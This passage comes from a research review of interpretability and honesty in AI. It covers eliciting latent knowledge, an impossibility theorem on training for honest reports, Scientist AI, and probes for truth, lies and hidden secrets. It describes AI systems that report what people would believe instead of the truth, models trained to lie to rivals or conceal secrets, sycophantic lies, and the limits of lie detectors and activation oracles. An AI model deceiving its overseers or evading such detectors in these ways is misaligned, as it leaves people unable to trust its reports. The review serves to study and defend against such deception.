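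In artificial systems that satisfied these conditions, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when the theory predicts recovery up to scale. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to tell whether a number below a million is divisible by 6, and used their method to extract three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 was harder to find. It scored 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, but unrelated properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14.

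The weak score for divisibility by 3 is hard to interpret. The method may have missed a variable that the networks compute, or the networks may use a shortcut that works only for numbers below a million. The theorem can't rule out either explanation, because nobody has shown that the networks satisfy its conditions. It also assumes that the number of factors is known in advance. Saulus and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing a recovered factor changes a network's answers as expected, which they could do with interchange interventions.

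### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Researchers studying large language models often begin by decomposing activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each direction, or feature, corresponds to one concept. If these were the features the language model uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find them again.

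In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. The language model was fixed, so the differences can only come from the interpretability method.

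Researchers usually decide whether two features are the same by comparing their directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in pairing the features of two autoencoders one to one and applying a threshold of 0.7 to the cosine of the angle between the directions in each pair. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

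The share of stable features depends heavily on how researchers set up the autoencoder. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied k, which sets how many features can be active at once. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none were with k = 256. At the two lower settings, features had generally become more stable with more training data up to that point. Statistics from a single autoencoder could also predict which of its features would reappear. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. Researchers can therefore get some warning of unreliable features without training many autoencoders.

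Two autoencoders can learn different features that represent the same information. Suppose one has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features in the directions (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). The largest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But each set consists of three perpendicular directions that span the space, so both can express the same vectors.

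Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something like this in practice in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across different models, layers and types of autoencoder, unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Together, they reflected low-dimensional spaces that reappeared across seeds, although each autoencoder divided those spaces differently. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. An explanation built on stable features is therefore safer than the 30% figure suggests, while a claim about one rare feature is more doubtful.

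Two features with matching directions may still do different jobs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also checking whether removing each one has the same effect on the network's output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this check rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

Conclusions about a network can also be more stable than the features used to reach them. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied small networks that solve equations from physics, using three autoencoders for each network. The matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how causal influence was localised was stable across networks trained from different seeds.

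*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends treating an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the model's true features, reporting their stability across seeds, and testing the effects of removing or activating them. Sparse decomposition is mathematically guaranteed to have a unique answer only when the true features are close to perpendicular, and language models probably break this condition because their features overlap. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model together with its autoencoder to make the features more nearly perpendicular. Changing the network this way makes the decomposition easier to identify, but the resulting features describe the altered model and may not describe the original.

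## Can training on answers make a predictor report what it knows?

A network can hold information that never appears in its answers. Since interpretability rarely singles out one explanation of a network, developers may prefer to ask the network questions and train it to answer honestly. But they can't check the answers they most need to be honest, so they can't reward the network for honesty in those cases.

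*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, often shortened to ELK. The task is to train a model to report what it knows about latent variables, which are facts about the world that the person asking cannot observe directly.

### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system operates the equipment in a vault that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted video would look good to a person. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look good.

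To predict the video correctly, the system normally has to account for the tampering, so it should contain that information somewhere. This holds only to the extent that the theft affects the future video. If a fake looked exactly like the diamond in every later frame, even an optimal predictor would not have to represent the difference.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes that people can label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce:

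- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the room into an answer. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

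Suppose the camera is accurate in every training scene. The diamond is in place in half of the scenes and missing in the rest, and people label all of them correctly. Both reporters give every label a probability of 1, so both have zero loss. Adding scenes with tampering that people notice would not help, because the human simulator would predict that they notice it. Both reporters are optimal, so the right one is not identifiable from the training loss.

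Now suppose that in 2% of the training scenes the diamond is gone, the camera shows it anyway, and people label the scene "yes". The human simulator still has zero loss. A direct translator that gives "no" a probability of 0.99 in these scenes has a loss of 4.6 nats on each, or 0.09 nats averaged over all scenes, and a translator that is certain of "no" has an infinite loss. The human simulator's output is the only one that minimizes cross-entropy here. Because those labels are wrong, training closer to the minimum makes the reporter less honest.

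Better sensors would reduce the number of wrong labels, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a capable enough system could find plans that fool all the sensors at once.

### Honesty in a causal model

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem. It uses causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. Chance nodes stand for facts about the environment, decision nodes for an agent's choices, and utility nodes for its training reward.

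The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question, and chooses an answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each measurement. It has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no record of sunshine and can't use it to score answers.

In this framework, an agent is a rule that assigns a way of answering to each version of the environment, such as one with a hotter climate. The agent is robustly capable if its answers earn the highest expected reward in every version. For example, suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, but the reward depends on the real wind. A robustly capable agent would stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements.

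An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world, and truthful if it is correct. If the agent's model gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, "sunny" is the honest answer even if the day turns out cloudy.

Feedback does reward honesty if the evaluator always knows the truth. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the agent expects 0.6 from "sunny" and 0.4 from "not sunny", so the honest answer has the higher expected reward. This holds even if the agent's model is wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent if its observations settle the question with certainty. For the weather reporter, the three measurements would have to determine exactly whether the sun shone. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents learn a causal model, so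 it also needs that theorem's conditions.

Evaluators who make mistakes can reward dishonesty. Suppose they judge sunshine by temperature and call a warm, overcast day "sunny" 90% of the time. The agent's model gives sunshine a probability of 0.2, but answering "sunny" has an expected reward of 0.9. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If training contains learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, as in the vault example with mislabelled scenes.

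Occasional random mistakes do less damage. If evaluators miss 30% of thefts at random, "no" is still the most likely verdict after a theft, so an agent that must give a single answer does best by answering honestly. But a reporter trained with cross-entropy would give "no" a probability of 0.7, even if it could tell for certain that the diamond was gone.

### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem covers the case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof is short:

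1. Define two scoring rules. One pays for the answer most likely to be true, and the other pays for the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict.
2. The evaluator is always right in the training environments, so both rules have the same best answers there.
3. In some other environment the evaluator is wrong, and there the best answers differ.
4. Take an agent that matches the evaluator's verdict in every environment. It is optimal under both rules throughout training, but it is dishonest in the other environment.
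5. If the training strategy may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce this one.

The argument depends mostly on the premise in step 5. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training may output either. Steps 1 to 4 show that a dishonest agent is among the optimal ones, as in the vault with an accurate camera. If training could output any of the optimal agents, the conclusion follows immediately. The conclusion doesn't include a probability, since "may" covers anything from a one-in-a-billion risk to near certainty.

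The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The proof doesn't support this broader claim, because a strategy that scores only behaviour need not be indifferent. In the network for y = 2x, for example, many pairs of weights are equally good, but the starting weights and the step size determine which pair gradient descent reaches. If developers knew that their training method favoured direct translators in the same way, the theorem would not apply to it.

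Nobody has shown that any method of training on answers makes a predictor report what it knows. The hope is that translation is simpler than simulating a human, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the room, whereas the human simulator also needs a model of human reasoning. But if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, translation could be more complicated. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties meant to favour the direct translator and concluded that none was sufficient.

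### Describing the evaluator

Developers could also try to change the training data so that honest and dishonest models no longer tie. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator, including its faults, to each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator and hope the model answers to suit that evaluator.

In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If s is spread evenly over that range, the average reward is the same for both responses, so training favors neither if the model cannot see s. Models trained without s in the prompt agreed with 47.9% of wrong answers, almost the same as the 47.4%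 before training. Models trained with s in the prompt agreed with an average of 21.6% over nine runs when s was set to 0 for the test, but in three of those runs the model stayed sycophantic.

A second experiment used politically slanted text. Models trained with labels describing the slant responded even-handedly to 64.8% of paired prompts when given the label "unbiased" at test time, compared with 49.8% for models trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the method recovered only part of the even-handedness lost through the slanted training.

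The addition task is easier than the vault in one important way: its training data contained cases that separated honesty from agreement. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user scored higher than agreeing. No evaluator of the vault detects the best tampering, so a model would have to extrapolate from evaluators with known faults to one with no faults. Harris and colleagues tested only a small extrapolation of that kind.

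### Latent statements in Scientist AI

The Scientist AI design, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, gives the model different targets for what is true and for what people would say. As the first section described, the training data record that a source made a claim, and the claim's truth is a separate hypothesis. Whenever the system explains why someone asserted X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the latent statements it proposes, and the Predictor must give that statement a probability. The Predictor thus gets a training signal about the truth of claims that nobody has checked.

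Suppose thieves steal the diamond from the vault in 1% of cases and fake the camera image in half of those. The camera always shows the diamond if it is there. A scale under the pedestal reads zero in 99% of thefts and, because of malfunctions, in 0.1% of other cases. These rates are the same whatever the camera shows. If the camera shows the diamond, the odds that it is really there are 0.99 to 0.005, or 198 to 1. If the scale also reads zero, the odds fall to 1 to 5, a probability of about 0.17, but a guard who watches only the screen will still say that the diamond is there.

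The posterior is therefore 0.17 for "the diamond is on the pedestal" and close to 1 for "the guard says that the diamond is on the pedestal". A human simulator that returns 0.99 for both has a KL divergence of 3.4 nats on the first statement. If training could compare every answer with the posterior, it would rule out the human simulator.

Training on answers usually can't do this, because the posterior for most latent statements is too hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues rely partly on consistency instead. The Predictor's probabilities for the latent statements feed into its final prediction, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion raises the loss. For instance, before anyone looks at the screen, the diamond is there with probability 0.99. The guard is certain to report the diamond if it is there and has a 0.5 probability of reporting it if it isn't, so the probability of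 a report must be 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. If the Predictor gave 0.9 for a report, that would be inconsistent with its other probabilities.

But consistency doesn't determine what a latent statement means. Suppose that in one Predictor, "the diamond is on the pedestal" means that the screen shows a diamond. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.995 and predicts that the guard will report the diamond if and only if the statement is true, so the probability of a report is again 0.995. This Predictor is consistent and predicts the guard just as well, but it would report that a stolen diamond was safe if the screen still showed it.

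### What ties factual wording to truth

Bengio and colleagues name two assumptions meant to rule out such misreadings. One is that, with enough data, the theories with the highest posterior probability will usually explain what people say through facts about the world. Facts cause beliefs, and a single fact, such as whether a compound has a certain property, can explain what many people say in many contexts. This argument is strongest when people's errors are unrelated. If everyone relies on the same misleading camera, the camera's footage explains their statements better than the truth does.

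The other assumption is that the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement. The argument is that the same words occur in measurements, deductions, paraphrases, translations and claims by many sources. A Predictor that took "the diamond is on the pedestal" to describe what the screen shows would also have to account for why people expect the scale to read zero when the statement is false. It could do so with extra variables, but a prior that favours short descriptions would give that account less weight.

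This penalty can be too small if some records are wrong. Suppose the misreading needs ten more bits, which makes its prior probability 1,024 times lower. The data-preparation system then wrongly records "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a fact on two occasions when only the camera showed it. If the correct reading allows for such errors 1% of the time, each wrong record is about 100 times more probable under the misreading. Together, the two are about 10,000 times more probable under it, which outweighs the penalty. The posterior would then have the same fault as the vault's mislabelled scenes, and no amount of optimisation would correct it. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checks on data quality.

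If the ambiguity is unresolved and the two readings are equally probable, the answer about the diamond is the average of 0.17 and 1, or 0.58. The apparent probability of theft still falls from 0.83 to 0.42, so a guardrail with a threshold between those values would not respond. Bengio and colleagues want the system to abstain when the meaning is uncertain, but a single averaged probability does not show whether the uncertainty is about the world or the wording.

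They describe both assumptions as empirical premises to test in a working system. One test compares answers to "X" with answers to "A said X", and others check whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. These tests could expose a Predictor that repeats common errors, but not one that reports what the best-informed people would believe, because that belief is correct on every question with a known answer.

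Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved ELK. The Predictor can report latent knowledge that it can put into words, but "non-verbal internal representations" might encode beliefs that no statement in the system expresses. They argue that their safety bound does not require a full solution because it concerns only the answers.

### Does the theorem apply to Scientist AI?

Friedl and colleagues state in a single sentence that their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, citing the 2025 account of the design. The two sides share an author, Francis Rhys Ward, who worked on both the theorem and the 2026 safety case.

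The theorem does not apply to the ideal objective J, because the theorem assumes that training scores answers by an evaluator's verdict and that honest and dishonest agents get the same score. J scores the answer about the diamond by its distance from the posterior, so the human simulator and an honest Predictor get different scores if J gives that query any weight. One could treat the posterior as the evaluator, but an agent that simulated it would do exactly what the designers want.

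Friedl and colleagues might still call that agent dishonest, because they define honesty by the agent's own model of the world, and a network's internal model could imply a different answer from the posterior. The agent would be honest by Bengio and colleagues' definition, which is faithfulness to the posterior.

The theorem's reasoning applies to any real training run in which the signals about latent statements are too weak to separate truth from appearance. If observed records and consistency leave two Predictors tied, and developers don't know which one their method favours, they can't be certain of getting the honest one. They also can't be certain of honest answers to queries that training never covers, because the loss doesn't constrain those answers. The theorem concerns single answers, but the argument about ties also works for probabilities. Bengio and colleagues have not yet specified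 how to construct J, so it is too early to tell how many such ties a working system would have.

### Searching for truth without labels

The theorem also leaves open methods that use a network's activations as well as its answers. An early one was contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It looks for a representation of truth without using any labels. For each question, researchers record the model's activations once with "yes" attached and once with "no" attached. A probe turns them into two probabilities, p₊ and p₋. Training minimises

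(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second prevents the probe from returning 0.5 for everything.

A probe that tracks truth meets both requirements, but so do many other probes. For example, a probe has zero loss if it returns p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions that mention a dog, and the reverse for all other questions. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can reach zero loss in this way using any yes-or-no feature of the questions that it can compute. They also found that in practice the method could pick out a character's opinion in the prompt instead of the right answer. Cross-entropy determines the optimal outputs on the data, but this loss doesn't even determine whether the probe reports truth or some other feature.

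Later methods without human labels have had some success. *Internal coherence maximization* searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with no human labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a counterpart trained on production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

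Such results may depend on truth being the most prominent feature of the data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of methods on data where something else is more prominent. The methods include contrast-consistent search, which is related to internal coherence maximization but takes less compute, and probes trained on an easy labelled task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger.

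In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but almost every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

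The methods also had difficulty when dangerous examples were rare. They had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones, given examples of which at least 99% were safe. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random malicious command above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the probe trained on the easy labelled task exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

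Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but every method was roughly as confident about them as it was about the maths. Combining several probes, or combining unlabelled data with easy labelled tasks, helped in some tests but not reliably. Such failures could go unnoticed where nobody has the right answers.

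### Truth probes and the same ambiguity

Probes trained on labelled statements avoid the free choice of feature, but their labels can be ambiguous in the same way as the vault's. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. A prompt contains a secret bit, which a language model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The model answers in a letter code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

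A probe fit only on conversations with allies could be detecting either the true bit or the answer the game prescribes, because the two are always the same there. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of a against the true bit has an AUROC of exactly 1 − a against the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every test trial. The true bit could still be read from the final layer in conversations with rivals: a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000. The probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations, averaged over three training runs. Someone who took it for a truth probe might conclude that the model had erased or hidden the truth. The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as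 many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from separating the two labels.

Accuracy on familiar cases did not reveal the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes fitted under different system prompts both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

These experiments show that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed Gemma's activations along the recovered direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the main experiments the prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, and a probe performed at chance through layer 16, then rose to 1.000 in later layers. This suggests that the probe detected something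 the model had computed, but no model in that version lied reliably.

The remedy requires examples in which the truth differs from the prescribed answer and the researcher knows the truth. Jayabahu could supply them because the experiment set the bit. In the vault, people would have to correctly label scenes with tampering that fools people. A probe fitted without such scenes might detect what a person would believe rather than what is true. The impossibility theorem, as worded, therefore doesn't cover reading the activations, but the ambiguity behind it remains.

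Truth probes for ordinary statements show similar reversals. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on statements without the word "not" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, although those from the middle layers worked well. One explanation is that the early probes detect whether the things a statement mentions belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated.

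*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of true and false statements worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies or lies told when the model was expected to lie. A probe trained on these expected lies had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the five types. Sycophantic lies were closer to the other types in models before chat training, so chat training may make sycophantic lies harder to detect.

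### Detecting lies and finding secrets

Some probes target deception directly. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. After the error was corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%.

How useful such a detector is depends on how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the corrected probe would flag about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 7% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. That may be acceptable if people can investigate every flagged response, but a flag alone isn't enough to establish that a particular answer is a lie.

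*Did you lie?* also raises a problem with how researchers test lie detectors. They often train a model to give false answers and then check whether a detector flags those answers. The training may have changed what the model represents as true, in which case the model isn't lying and has no hidden belief to find.

Planting a secret in a model makes it easier to know what a method should find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides three families of models trained to conceal something when asked directly: a keyword such as "gold", a hidden instruction that the model follows, or the user's gender. Chinese language models that censor political topics can also serve as a test, though they weren't built as one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking such a model to judge its own answer detected falsehoods well,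 and that probes were an alternative that required less computation. A model may therefore reveal in one kind of answer what it withholds in another, although a model that concealed information more consistently might not.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, without seeing the text that produced them. Its answers can therefore say more than a probe's yes or no. *Telling FIBS* (2026) mainly finds that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words. It also uses an activation oracle as a second check on models that deny having hidden goals. The probe reads six layers at the end of the conversation, while the oracle reads all 64 layers at every position.

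An oracle can give an answer that sounds informative without using the information of interest. It may reconstruct the text near the activations and answer from that. Some of the wrong answers in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) repeat a word from the prompt or the question. The oracles' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.66, which helps an auditor decide what to check first but leaves many errors among the confident answers. Further training can also make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after training on activations from models with secret words.
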